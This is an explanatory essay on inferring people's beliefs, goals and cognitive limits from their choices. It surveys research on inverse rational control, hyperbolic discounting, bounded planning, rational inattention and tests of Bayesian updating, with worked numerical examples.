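Suppose a woman in a hired car is approaching a stop line at 10 metres per second. She starts braking 10 metres before the line, because her own car loses 5 metres per second of speed every second and would stop in that distance. The hired car loses only 4, so it needs 12.5 metres and stops 2.5 metres past the line. If an analyst knows that she was aiming for the line, the analyst can work out from where she started braking how strong she thought the brakes were. An analyst who assumed instead that she knew the car would have to conclude that she wanted to stop past the line.

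The woman's position is always known, so the analyst has only one fixed belief to recover. The firefly agent's belief about where it is changes at every step, so the observer has to reconstruct each of these beliefs and the assumptions that produced them. Wu and colleagues say that Reddy, Dragan and Levine, among others, had already estimated rewards and beliefs about dynamics together, but only for fully visible states.

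### Following a moving target

People's beliefs can be estimated in the same way even in a simple task. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (Straub and Rothkopf, 2022) reanalyses published data from three people who used a mouse to track a blob that wandered at random on a screen. Psychologists use such tasks to measure eyesight because a few minutes of tracking can replace hundreds of questions about what a person saw. The usual analysis treats every tracking error as a failure to see the blob clearly.

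That analysis uses the *Kalman filter*, which is Bayes' rule for a moving quantity with bell-shaped errors. At each step the viewer predicts where the blob is, sees it imperfectly and corrects the prediction:

new estimate = prediction + K × (observation − prediction)

The best value of K depends on how far the viewer thinks the blob moves relative to the size of their visual errors. Suppose a viewer's observations are typically wrong by 6 units and she thinks the blob typically moves 1 unit per step. Her best K is about 0.15, so she corrects her estimate by 15% of the apparent error each time. A man whose observations are typically wrong by 12 units, and who thinks the blob typically moves 2 units per step, has the same best K. They will follow the blob with the same average lag, but his cursor will jitter about twice as much because his visual errors are twice as large. The amount of jitter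 can therefore help to distinguish poor eyesight from a mistaken belief about the blob.

Lag and jitter have other causes too. Moving the mouse takes effort, so someone who wants to save it will trail further behind, and unsteady hands add jitter. Straub and Rothkopf therefore compared four models. The first was the Kalman filter alone, and each of the others added one element to the model before it. These were, in order, the hand's movement with its random variation, a cost for effort, and the person's own beliefs about how the blob moves. In simulations, the models that left out the cost of effort overestimated how badly people saw. The full model did much better. After two minutes of simulated tracking, its 95% intervals for visual uncertainty ran on average from 0.8 to 1.3 times the true value.

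Straub and Rothkopf checked the results for the three real people against a conventional test in which the same people judged the position of the same blobs. At all but the lowest contrast, the Kalman filter's estimates of their visual uncertainty were on average 3.46 times the conventional ones, and the full model's were 2.39 times. The full model therefore reduces the disagreement but leaves much of it unexplained. At the lowest contrast the ratios were 5.87 and 4.40, and Straub and Rothkopf suggest that people may sometimes have stopped trying to follow a blob they could still see.

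Each movement of the blob was independent of the one before, but judging by their estimated beliefs, two of the three people tracked it as if it had a velocity and would tend to keep going in the same direction. The full model predicted the behaviour of all three better than the other models, even after a correction for its extra parameters. In another experiment, where three people followed a target with a finger, the full model was best for two of them and a model with correct beliefs was best for the third, so the method does not find a false belief in everyone.

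But the full model includes the cursor's position and not the hand's momentum. An arm that is slow to change direction would also overshoot when the blob turned, and this overshoot might appear in the model as a belief about the blob.

In *Computational elements of natural vision*, Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025) want to use inverse models to study more natural behaviour, such as walking over rough ground. They describe research in which walkers planned at least five steps ahead and took longer routes to avoid changes in height. How much further they were willing to walk depended on their leg length, which suggests that people have quite accurate beliefs about what their own bodies can do.

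### Expecting the next signal

Response times can also reveal beliefs, since people react faster to what they expect. In *Tracking the contribution of inductive bias to individualised internal models*, Török, Nagy and colleagues (2022) used response times to find out what people believed about a sequence while they were learning it. A signal appeared at one of four places on a screen, and participants pressed the matching key as quickly and accurately as they could. They did this about 2,100 times a day for eight days.

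Every other signal followed a fixed pattern of four places, and the signals in between were random. The researchers did not tell the participants about the pattern. It is hard to notice because the latest signal on its own does not help predict the next one, and the useful information is always two signals back.

Török and colleagues used a very flexible class of models, so they did not have to assume that people had learned the pattern or any other particular rule. In these models, the person imagines some number of hidden states, each of which makes certain signals more likely and leads to other states with certain probabilities. The researchers estimated both the number of states and the probabilities. To link these beliefs to behaviour, they assumed that the average response time depends on the logarithm of the probability that the person gave to the signal. They fitted each person's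 model to part of a day's responses and tested it on another part of the same day. For one example participant, the model explained 28% of the variation in individual response times, which is a lot because single key presses are so erratic.

In the first days, most people's expectations were closest to a simple Markov model, in which each signal depends on the previous one. They were apparently looking for a regularity that the sequence did not contain. Over the following days their expectations gradually shifted towards the true structure, at very different speeds in different people. An analyst who assumed that people's beliefs were correct from the start would have treated the early responses as mostly noise, even though they were partly predictable, but only from the wrong model of the sequence.

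The method depends on the assumed link between people's expectations and how fast they respond. Török and colleagues tested the fitted models on other tasks and on sequences with different statistics, which makes it less likely that the models described only motor habits.

### Tennis players

Professional tennis players want to win, so an observer doesn't have to estimate their reward and can concentrate on what they believe. Suppose a server wins 68% of points when he serves wide and 62% when he serves down the middle. He should serve wide more often, until his opponents come to expect it and the advantage disappears. If he keeps using both equally often, he probably thinks they work equally well. He may also be limiting his wide serves because they hurt his shoulder, which the win rate doesn't measure.

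Walker and Wooders (2001) found that professional tennis players' choices of serve direction were broadly consistent with equal win rates across directions. Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong (2025) came to the opposite conclusion. According to *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (Sandholtz, Hanson and colleagues, 2026), Anderson and colleagues tested whole service games instead of single points, and used dynamic programming to compute the best strategy against each opponent. Anderson and colleagues argue that many elite players could win significantly more often by using that strategy. If these players are trying to win, either they are mistaken about how well their serves work or they are not making good use of what they know.

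A simpler approach might be to ask players what they believe. Sandholtz and colleagues did this with eight members of the Brigham Young University men's team. Each player chose the targets he thought best for serves to four parts of the court, and an assistant marked them with tape. The players then hit 567 serves in total, and the researchers recorded where each one landed. A serve close to the line is harder to return but more likely to go out, so the best target depends on how accurate the player is. The researchers estimated each player's accuracy and combined it with a separate model of how much a serve is worth at each landing point.

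The serves usually centred farther from the lines than the players' stated targets. This was true in 57 of 64 cases, counting each player, each part of the court, and first and second serves separately. The centres were still closer to the lines than the estimated best targets in 44 cases, but they were much nearer to the best targets than the stated targets were. The difference between the stated target and the centre was largest on second serves, when a fault loses the point, even though the players had said they would aim at the same places on first and second serves.

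An observer who relied on what the players said would therefore have thought them more reckless than they are. It is less clear what they believed while serving. A player may have aimed further inside the lines than he had said he would, or he may have aimed at the cross with a swing that regularly sent the ball elsewhere. There were also only about nine serves per case, and some players heard their teammates choose targets before choosing their own. But the results suggest that people can know how to do something better than they can describe it. If so, their actions may be better evidence of what they have learned than their answers are.

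### How ordinary observers do it

People without statistical training seem to make similar inferences all the time. Suppose a man walks past an open café to the next corner, sees that a bakery is shut, and comes back to the café. Most onlookers would conclude that he preferred the bakery and had thought it might be open. They have to infer his preference and his belief together, because he would have had no reason to walk to the corner if he had known the bakery was shut, and he would have stopped at the café the first time if he had preferred it.

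Psychologists call the formal version of this idea *Bayesian theory of mind*. The observer has a rough model of how people choose actions given their beliefs and desires, and uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the actions to those beliefs and desires. Baker, Jara-Ettinger, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) applied it in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, which Wu and colleagues regard as the work closest to their own. They point out that the hidden facts in the 2017 paper stay the same until the person discovers them, like the shutters on the bakery, whereas the food in their own study's boxes comes and goes.

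More recently, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, used the same approach to explain why people can see the same punishment and draw opposite conclusions from it. In their model, observers imagine that an authority chooses a punishment by adding up three considerations:

U = α₁ × (benefit to the authority) + α₂ × (effect on the person punished) + α₃ × (fit between punishment and wrong)

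The weights describe the authority's selfishness, attitude towards the person punished and concern for justice. Observers don't know any of these weights for certain, and may not know how wrong the act was, so they have to estimate all of these together from what the authority did.

In the first of three studies, 358 people read about imaginary societies in which, for example, someone was caught "daxing" and an authority could take away all, half or none of their "jats". The made-up words prevented people from relying on existing opinions. People generally thought an act was more wrong if the authority had punished it. This effect was strongest when they had read that the authority cared about justice, and was nearly halved when they had read that it did not particularly care. People also used the punishment to judge the authority. Punishing an act they already knew was wrong made the authority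 seem more just, while punishing one they knew was harmless made it seem less just and more biased. The model predicted these patterns in scenarios that the researchers had not used to fit it.

Two people can disagree more about an authority after seeing it do the same thing. Suppose that a fair authority punishes 90% of wrong acts and 10% of harmless ones, while a biased authority punishes 80% of both. Two students each think there is a 20% chance that their university's leaders are biased. The first thinks there is a 50% chance that a protest is wrong, and the second thinks there is a 10% chance. The leaders then suspend the protesters. By Bayes' rule, the first student should now think it 79% likely that the protest was wrong and 29% likely that the leaders are biased. For the second student, those probabilities should be 29% and 53%. Only the second student now thinks the leaders are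 probably biased, although both began with the same opinion of them and neither made a mistake in reasoning.

Radkani and colleagues emphasise that the observers' model of the authority doesn't have to be correct. Their results are evidence about how people interpret one another, but don't show that the interpretations are accurate. If real authorities mostly punish out of habit, or because the rules require it, both students could be quite wrong about the leaders' motives.

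## How are limits on thinking and attention built into the inference?

Inverse rational control allows people to be wrong about the world, but assumes that they plan well given what they believe. People also get tired, look only a few steps ahead and give in to temptation. Softmax choice treats the resulting mistakes as random. That is reasonable when they are random, but many mistakes go the same way every time.

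Suppose a man can spend the evening watching a film, which he enjoys at once, or go to bed early and feel rested the next day. The film is worth 10 to him and feeling rested is worth 15. Like many people, he follows *hyperbolic discounting*, which here means dividing the value of a reward by one plus the delay in days. Three days before, the film is worth 10/4 = 2.5, and feeling rested, which comes a day later, is worth 15/5 = 3, so he plans an early night. On the evening itself, the film is worth 10 and feeling rested is worth only 15/2 = 7.5, so he watches the film.

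A constant discount factor β can't produce this reversal. Three days ahead he would compare 10β³ with 15β⁴, and on the evening he would compare 10 with 15β. These two comparisons always give the same result.

Suppose an observer sees the man watch a film on each of ten evenings, and assumes that only random noise makes him depart from his preferences. Under softmax the better option is always the more likely one, however large the noise, so the observer has to conclude that the man prefers films to feeling rested. If the observer ignores the delay, uses a noise parameter of 5, and starts with even odds on whether the film is worth 15 and feeling rested 10 or the other way round, then after ten evenings the odds are about 22,000 to 1 that the film is worth more, which is wrong. If the observer also sees the man plan ten early nights in advance, the plans and the films cancel out, and the man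 looks indifferent and very erratic even though his behaviour is perfectly predictable.

A man who watches films every night may simply like films and not seriously intend to follow his plans. This is less likely if he gives up something to stick to them, for example by paying for a gym class at six in the morning.

### Inferring the bias along with the preference

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, put the bias into the model of the person and estimated it together with the preferences. In their model, the expected utility of action *a* in state *s*, seen from a distance of *d* steps, is

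EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[ EU(s′, a′, d + 1) ]

where *k* is the strength of the discounting. It is 1 for the man with the film, and 0 for someone who doesn't discount at all. The person chooses by softmax, with *d* set to zero for the present choice.

The formula also needs an assumption about *a*′, the person's next action. A *naive* person expects their later choices to match what they want now. A *sophisticated* person knows that the temptation will be stronger when it is close, and predicts their own choices correctly.

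Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small street map that has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. The shortest route to the café passes one of the doughnut shops. A naive walker who prefers the café takes this route and ends up eating doughnuts. A sophisticated walker with the same preferences takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Someone who had wanted doughnuts all along would probably have gone to the other branch, which was closer to the naive walker's starting point.

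To work backwards from behaviour, the computer applies Bayes' rule to every combination of utilities, beliefs, discount strength, noise and type of person. In one test, a walker chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The inference gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, because the café visit involved the longer route. A model without the bias inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise.

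Evans and colleagues also asked 50 people about the same three walks, and 54% said that the walker preferred the café. The margin was 7 points either way, so an even split is possible. In another experiment, 120 people had seen the walker go to the café twice and knew that the walker knew the area. They gave the highest ratings to explanations based on temptation. Without this background, both people and the model favoured other explanations, such as the walker not knowing that the nearer doughnut shop was open. Allowing for bias adds possible explanations, so the observer needs more evidence to choose among them. The experiments show only that the model's inferences resemble those of onlookers, who can be wrong.

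### Looking only so far ahead

Many mistakes happen because the person stopped thinking too soon, not because of temptation. Under softmax, the chance of a mistake depends on how much it lowers the payoff, not on how hard it is to notice. Suppose two blunders would each lose a chess player 3 points, but an opponent can punish the first immediately and the second only after four more moves. With a noise parameter of 1 and one good alternative, softmax predicts that the player makes each blunder about 5% of the time. A real player would hardly ever make the first blunder but would make the second quite often.

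Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, replace the noise parameter with a *budget*, the number of steps a person's search runs for before they act. The observer doesn't know the budget, so the probability of an action is an average over the possible budgets *n*:

P(a | s) = Σ P(n | person) π(a | s; R, n)

Here π(*a* | *s*; *R*, *n*) is the probability that someone with reward *R* who stops after *n* steps takes action *a*. Suppose that players who look two moves ahead fall for a certain trap 60% of the time, and players who look four moves ahead fall for it 5% of the time. If both kinds are equally common, a randomly chosen player has a 32.5% chance of falling for it. If the player does fall for it, there is a 92% chance that they look only two moves ahead.

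Many planning methods improve their answer step by step, so a search that runs for 20 steps also produces the answers for every smaller budget. This saves the time of running a separate search for each one.

Jacob and colleagues tested the idea on simulated walkers in a maze, people describing colours to a partner, and human chess games. In the maze and in chess, the model predicted the next action. In the colour game, it inferred which of three colours the speaker meant. The table gives the percentage it got right. The rival parameter is softmax noise in the maze and the colour game, and how far a player's calculations override first instincts in chess.

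| Task | Best fixed budget | Fitted rival parameter | Fitted budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 16 | 20 | 44 |
| Colours, grouped by skill | 83.3 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Chess, grouped by rating | 43.6 | 43.8 | 44.2 |

The large improvement is in the maze, where the simulated walkers had the kind of budget the model assumed. With real people the budget model was hardly better, and when the researchers grouped the colour games by difficulty instead of skill, it was slightly worse, at 82.7% against 83.5%.

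In the colour game, the weakest pairs used words literally, while speakers in the stronger pairs sometimes considered how a listener would understand them. In chess, the fitted budgets were larger for players with higher ratings, for stronger opponents and for slower games. The researchers estimated each group's budget separately, so the budgets could have followed a different order. But strong players usually meet strong opponents, so it is unclear whether budgets were larger against strong opponents because people think harder against them or because the people who face them are better players.

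People with limited foresight sometimes fail completely, but their failed plans can still show what they wanted. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses a maze with three coloured gems behind locked doors and keys that each work only once. One player uses a key on a door that leads towards the blue gem, and then has no key for the next door. An observer who assumed good planning would rule out the blue gem, because a good planner who wanted it would not have wasted the key.

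In their model, the player draws a search budget at random and explores possible moves in imagination until it runs out. The probability of exploring a state *s* next is proportional to

exp( −[c(s) + h(s, g)]/γ )

where *c* is the cost of getting there, *h* is a rough guess at the remaining distance to the goal *g*, and γ is the randomness of the search. The player then carries out this partial plan and starts again from wherever it ends.

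The observer is a computer program that keeps a set of guesses, each combining a goal with a partial plan. After each of the player's moves, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted that move and less to the others. The program extends a plan only when the player reaches its end, so it doesn't have to solve the whole maze for every possible goal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared these inferences with those of eight people who watched the same ten paths. The correlation was 0.89, against 0.51 for a method that assumed softmax choice. When a player turned back to fetch a second key, the people quickly revised their guesses about the goal, but the softmax method did not, because it treats undoing a move as a fairly likely slip.

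In a larger test on simulated players, the planning model ranked the right gem first 74% of the time after a quarter of each path, compared with 44% for softmax. After three quarters, softmax was slightly ahead, at 80% to 74%, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had given it the complete paths in advance. On paths from five real people, the planning model found the right gem 79% of the time after three quarters of the path, compared with 33% for guessing.

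### Paying for information

Thinking is not the only thing that takes effort. The woman with the umbrella could look up the forecast, study the clouds and ask a neighbour, but she has other things to do in the morning. The economist Christopher Sims pioneered the theory of *rational inattention*, in which people choose how much to find out. In the version that Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019) use in *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, a person first chooses how reliably to observe the state of the world, and then takes the best action given what they see. The best way of observing is the one that maximises

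expected utility of the resulting actions − cost of the information

Sims measured the amount of information by how much the signal *y* tells the person about the state *x*, on average:

I = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

This quantity, called *mutual information*, is zero if the person learns nothing. If each unit costs λ, the best decision rule has a simple form, which the economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay derived:

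P(a | x) = P(a) exp(u(x, a)/λ) / Σ P(a′) exp(u(x, a′)/λ)

This is softmax with the addition of *P*(*a*), which is how often the person takes action *a* overall. *P*(*a*) pulls every choice towards what they usually do.

In the umbrella example, carrying it causes 1 unit of annoyance and getting wet causes 5. Suppose it rains on 10% of days and getting a unit of information also causes 1 unit of annoyance. This formula implies that she should carry the umbrella on 90% of rainy days and 6% of dry ones. If she moves to a town where it rains on 20% of days, those figures should rise to 96% and 14%. Her tastes and the annoyance of getting information are the same in both towns, but she carries the umbrella unnecessarily more than twice as often in the second. Ordinary softmax with a noise parameter of 1 would give 98% and 27% in both towns, because it assumes that she sees the weather perfectly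 and ignores how common rain is.

If rain fell on fewer than about 1% of days, she should never check and never carry the umbrella. To an observer this would look like habit, and an observer who used softmax might conclude that she didn't mind getting wet.

### Misreading the evidence or deciding too soon

A person can also misjudge evidence after gathering it. Suppose that half of a clinic's patients have a disease, and that each test for it is 70% accurate. One doctor thinks the tests are 80% accurate and makes a diagnosis once she is 90% sure. After two positive tests, she puts the chance of disease at 94% and stops. Her colleague knows how accurate the tests are, and after the same two results he puts the chance at 84%. He also stops, because he needs to be only 80% sure.

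With these patients they will always act the same way, since each stops when the positive results outnumber the negative ones by two, or the reverse. But if they move to a clinic where only a fifth of patients have the disease, she will need three more positive results than negative ones before she diagnoses it, and he will need four. An observer who saw them only in the first clinic could not tell which of them needed to learn more about the test and which needed to be more patient.

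Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, separate how people turn observations into beliefs, which they call *recognition*, from how they turn beliefs into actions. One of their examples, *inverse bounded rational control*, estimates limits on both. In slightly simplified notation, the main equations are

π(a | b) ∝ π₀(a) exp( Q(b, a)/α )

q(m | b, a) ∝ q₀(m) exp( K(b, a, m)/ω )

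The first equation describes how a doctor with belief *b* makes decisions. She starts from a default rule π₀, such as a clinical guideline, and departs from it when another action is valuable enough. A large α means that she rarely does so.

The second equation describes how she thinks the world works. Each *m* is a possible account of the world, including how accurate the tests are. *q*₀(*m*) is how strongly the evidence supports that account, and *K* is how well things would turn out for her if it were true. When ω is small and positive, she gives extra weight to the accounts that suit her, which is a form of wishful thinking. When ω is very large, she follows the evidence. A third parameter measures how much she resists changing her beliefs.

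Jarrett and colleagues simulated one doctor who overrated the tests and another who read them correctly but required less certainty before diagnosing. Both tended to diagnose after two positive tests, when an unbiased doctor would have waited for a third. For both, the simulated penalty for a wrong diagnosis was 3.6 times the reward for a right one. Ordinary reward inference estimated this ratio at 2.7 for one doctor and 2.6 for the other, with a margin of about 0.3 for each. Both estimates were too low, and they were too close together to distinguish the doctors. The full model distinguished them using 1,000 simulated cases.

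It could do this partly because the researchers specified the reward. They argue that an investigator can often say what a doctor should aim for, and then ask how far the doctor's behaviour departs from that aim. This is a sensible way to audit a clinic, but any real difference in values will appear as a bias.

The same problem affects their analysis of records for 1,737 patients in a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease. They assumed a cost of 1 unit for an MRI scan and a reward of 2.5 for reaching 90% certainty about a patient's condition. Given those values, doctors seemed somewhat optimistic overall, with an ω of 3.9, but almost neutral about women, people over 75 and carriers of a gene that raises the risk, for whom ω was between about 600 and 2,300. Jarrett and colleagues note that these attitudes agree with medical knowledge about who is at risk. The doctors may also have thought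 a scan was worth more for those patients. Jarrett and colleagues call the fitted parameters an "as-if" interpretation of behaviour and do not claim that they describe how doctors actually think.

### The best use of limited thinking

A woman who sometimes gets wet because she didn't check the forecast may still be making good use of her mornings. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have developed this idea under the name *resource rationality*. A resource-rational person uses the way of thinking *h* that maximises

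E[ utility | h ] − cost of h

Suppose a man is choosing a phone contract. Comparing a second offer with the first would save him £20 on average, comparing a third would save another £8, and a fourth another £3. Each comparison takes ten minutes, which he values at £5. He should stop after three offers, even though he will probably miss a slightly better one.

Resource rationality, as a model of behaviour, predicts that he will stop there. An observer who accepts the model can also infer how much the man values his time from when he stops. If he stops after three offers, ten minutes must be worth between £3 and £8 to him. Resource rationality can also serve as a standard, by which it is a mistake to spend the whole afternoon on the comparison or to sign the first contract one sees.

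A model that assumes people think as much as is worth the effort can describe them wrongly and still be the right standard for judging them. Jacob and colleagues' budgets, for instance, describe how far chess players search, but not whether searching further would have been worth the effort. A player who moves too quickly out of overconfidence has too small a budget. Working out how much to think also takes thought, so people may instead learn from experience roughly how much attention each kind of problem deserves. They would then probably do worse on unfamiliar kinds.

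A sceptic will object that no behaviour could count against the theory if the observer can choose a new cost for every case. If the man signs the first contract, the observer can say his time is worth more than £20 for ten minutes. If he compares offers all afternoon, the observer can say he enjoys it.

One answer is to measure the cost separately, for example by offering the man money for ten minutes of some equally dull work. Another is a test developed by the economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean, which leaves the cost of information almost completely open but can still fail. Hoiles and colleagues describe its two conditions. The first is that each action must be the best one given what the person knew when taking it:

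Σ p(x | a) [ u(x, a) − u(x, b) ] ≥ 0 for every alternative b

In the umbrella example with 10% rain, it should be raining on 64% of the days when the woman carries her umbrella and on about 1% of the other days. She passes, since carrying it is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 20%. If it rained on only 15% of the days when she carried it, she would fail, because she would do better to leave it at home on those days, however much effort she had put into finding out about the weather.

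The second condition is that a person must not be able to gain by swapping her levels of attention between different decision problems. Suppose a student earns £1 for each correct answer in one quiz and £10 in an equally difficult one, and gets 90% right in the £1 quiz and 70% in the £10 quiz. Her expected earnings from one question of each kind are £7.90. If she swapped her levels of attention, she would earn £9.70. Her total cost of attention would be the same because the quizzes are equally difficult, so no cost of information can explain her behaviour.

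The sceptic could reply that the prize made her nervous, so attention cost more in the high-stakes quiz. But then the cost no longer depends only on what she learns, and an experimenter can check for nerves in other ways. The test is much weaker when the observer doesn't know the utilities, because a utility of zero for every outcome satisfies both conditions, just as a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal in Ng and Russell's analysis.

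Hoiles and colleagues applied the test to about 140,000 YouTube videos. They treated each group of around 3,500 viewers as one person who learns something about a video's popularity and then chooses a response, defined as the number of comments and the balance of likes and dislikes. Most groups behaved consistently with rational inattention, and the estimated utilities suggested that people prefer to comment on popular videos. This is weak evidence that individual viewers were weighing the effort of paying attention, because a group of thousands doesn't make one decision, and a video with more viewers would attract more comments even if none of them cared how popular it was.

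### When the observer has the wrong model of the person

Errors in an observer's model of a person can still matter even with unlimited data, as Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024) show in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*. A ship's captain values three ports at 10, 5 and 1, and entering shark-infested water costs 100. The route to the best port runs close to the sharks. The captain is tired and knows he might steer badly, so he heads for the second-best port. If, for example, he has a 10% chance of hitting the sharks on the way to the best port, that route is worth only 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1.

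An observer who knows the sea perfectly and assumes that the captain steers perfectly can't explain this choice by the captain's true values, because a perfect captain with those values would go to the best port. Standard inverse reinforcement learning usually leaves too many possible rewards, but here it also excludes the true one. Çelikok and colleagues prove that this can happen when processing information takes people effort, and they define a wider set of rewards that includes the true one.

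Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulations to measure the effect of a wrong model. Nobody knows a real person's true reward, so they created artificial people whose rewards they did know, and introduced biases by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. Some of these people discounted the future too heavily, while others overestimated the chance of good outcomes or their own control over events. An observer who treated such people as merely noisy sometimes did worse than one who ignored their behaviour and kept the prior. The same is true of the man and his films, where an observer who stayed at 50% would have been closer to the truth than one at 22,000 to 1.

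Even so, in the methods that Rawat and Rust survey, both economists and machine learning researchers still assume good planning.

Chan and colleagues found that a biased person's behaviour can reveal more about what they want than a perfectly rational person's, provided the observer knows the bias. In small random worlds with 64 possible rewards, every bias they tried had this effect at some strengths, except one that distorted the size of gains and losses. For example, a driver who plans well may stay in her lane whether or not she likes going fast, because overtaking would gain her nothing in the end. A short-sighted driver who likes speed will try to overtake anyway, which reveals his preference.

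Random slips can be informative for a similar reason. If the retired man who always goes to the park chose by softmax instead, with a noise parameter of 1, he would go on 73% of days when the park was worth 1 unit more than staying at home, and on 95% when it was worth 3 more. An observer could then infer how strong his preference was from how often he stayed at home.

Chan and colleagues also found that an observer who assumes the right kind of bias but the wrong strength can still do better than one who assumes noise. Someone who knew that the man with the film discounts hyperbolically, but took *k* to be 0.8 instead of 1, would calculate that an early night is worth 8.3 to him on the evening itself. They would still expect him to watch the film, and wouldn't conclude from his watching it that he doesn't care about being rested.

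## How can the rule a person follows be identified directly?

The methods so far all assume that people are trying to get what they want, within the limits of their beliefs and reasoning ability. An observer can avoid that assumption by listing rules people might follow, sensible or not, and checking which best fits their behaviour. Learning a person's whole decision rule from the data would also avoid it, but choosing from a short list requires much less data.

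Suppose an observer watches the woman with the umbrella for 20 mornings. Under rule A, she takes the umbrella when the forecast puts the chance of rain above 20%. Under rule B, she takes it when the sky is grey. Of her 20 choices, 18 fit rule A and 14 fit rule B. Neither rule is perfect, so the observer allows an error rate *e*, the probability that she departs from her rule on any given morning. If *f* choices fit a rule and *m* don't, the probability of the whole record is

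(1 − e)ᶠ × eᵐ

This probability is highest when *e* equals the share of choices that don't fit the rule, which is 10% for rule A and 30% for rule B. It is then 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1², or about 0.0015, under rule A, and 0.7¹⁴ × 0.3⁶, or about 0.000005, under rule B. The record is therefore about 300 times as likely under rule A as under rule B. All of this evidence comes from mornings when the rules disagree, such as a grey one with a forecast of 5%.

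### Too many rules, or too few

Rule A still gets two mornings wrong. The observer could remove these errors with a rule that lists what she did on each of the 20 days. That rule gives the record a probability of 1, about 670 times the probability under rule A. But there are about a million possible lists of 20 yes-or-no choices, and the observer had no reason to pick this one before seeing the record. If each list starts with a millionth of rule A's credibility, rule A is still about 1,500 times more credible than this list after the record is taken into account. Penalties for complexity work roughly this way. A more flexible explanation has to fit the data better by enough to make up for all the other versions of it that the researcher could have chosen.

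The opposite problem is that the true rule may not be on the list. Perhaps the woman follows the forecast except on days when she drives to work, and both misses were on those days. The method would still choose rule A and report a 10% error rate, although she made no errors. If rule A had also been missing, the method would have chosen rule B and reported a 30% error rate. A high error rate, or errors that cluster in one kind of situation, can therefore be a sign that the true rule is missing. *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks* (2025) makes a similar point about animals, whose real learning rules may not take any form researchers have considered.

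### Do people update by Bayes' rule?

In *Are People Bayesian?*, El-Gamal and Grether (1995) used this approach to study how people combine new evidence with what they already know. They recruited 257 students at four Californian colleges and showed them balls drawn from one of two bingo cages. Cage A held four balls marked N and two marked G, and cage B held three of each. The experimenters picked the cage at random, and the students knew the chance of cage A (1/3, 1/2 or 2/3) but not which cage had been picked. After seeing six balls drawn, each put back before the next draw, the students said which cage they thought the balls came from. Each student made between 14 and 21 of these choices and found out only at the end whether they had been right.

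An N is 4/3 times as likely to come from cage A as from cage B, and a G is 2/3 times as likely. Four N's and two G's are therefore (4/3)⁴ × (2/3)², or about 1.4, times as likely to come from cage A. If the cages started out equally likely, a student should choose A. If cage A started with a 1/3 chance, its odds were 1 to 2 and are now about 0.7 to 1, so the student should choose B. The same calculation for the other cases shows that a student who follows Bayes' rule chooses cage A after more than four N's when its prior chance is 1/3, more than three when it is 1/2, and more than two when it is 2/3.

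El-Gamal and Grether considered only rules with one cutoff for each prior, which left 512 of the roughly two million ways of responding to the 21 situations. Besides Bayes' rule, with cutoffs (4, 3, 2), two others mattered. Under *representativeness* (3, 3, 3), a student ignores the prior and picks the cage the sample looks more like. Under *conservatism*, for example (5, 3, 1), a student gives the prior too much weight.

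The computer assigned each student to the rule that fitted them best. The table shows the number of students assigned to each rule and the share of all choices that departed from the assigned rule.

| Rules allowed | Bayes' rule | Representativeness | Conservatism | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 257 | – | – | 19% |
| Two | 162 | 95 | – | 15% |
| Three | 120 | 93 | 44 | 14% |

El-Gamal and Grether's penalty divides the likelihood by 1,024 for each rule, then once for each student by the number of rules that student could have been assigned to. To justify a third rule, the log-likelihood had to rise by about 111, but it rose by only about 98. They therefore settled on two rules for the students as a whole, with 63% using Bayes' rule and 37% ignoring the prior. Paying for accuracy seemed to help. Among students who could win $10 for a correct answer, 68% were closest to Bayes' rule,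 compared with 58% of those paid a flat fee.

In *Uncovering Behavioral Strategies*, an earlier working paper, El-Gamal and Grether proved that the procedure finds the right rules given enough people and enough choices from each. These students made rather few choices that could distinguish Bayes' rule from representativeness, because the two rules disagree in only two of the 21 situations, and a typical student met those situations about four times. In simulations with a similar number of choices, the procedure misclassified around 15% of the people who used Bayes' rule.

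The model also assumes that errors are equally common for every decision, but the students' choices suggest that people make more mistakes when the decision is close, as softmax predicts. Only 1 choice in 48 went against both rules when the balls were all G's and the prior favoured cage B, compared with 79 out of 371 when there were four N's and the cages started out equally likely.

Choices that fit Bayes' rule also don't show that a student calculated anything. A student could get the same three cutoffs by starting from "more than three N's" and moving the cutoff by one ball when the prior favours one of the cages.

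### People and ChatGPT

In *Who is More Bayesian*, Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data from these students and from 79 more at the University of Wisconsin. They added 46 people whom Holt and Smith had asked to state the probability of cage A instead of choosing a cage. Mu and colleagues agree that Bayes' rule is the best single description of people's choices, and that a significant share of people give too much weight to either the prior or the sample.

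The measure of performance is *efficiency*, a person's chance of picking the right cage divided by the chance that Bayes' rule would give. Counting disagreements with Bayes' rule would treat all mistakes as equally bad. After four N's with a prior of 1/3, the choice that goes against Bayes' rule still has a 41% chance of being correct. After six N's with a prior of 2/3, it has an 8% chance.

People's efficiency was above 96% both at Wisconsin and in Holt and Smith's experiments, but this is little evidence of which rule they used. In the 1995 design, with the three priors equally common, a student who always ignored the prior but made no other mistakes would also have an efficiency of about 96%.

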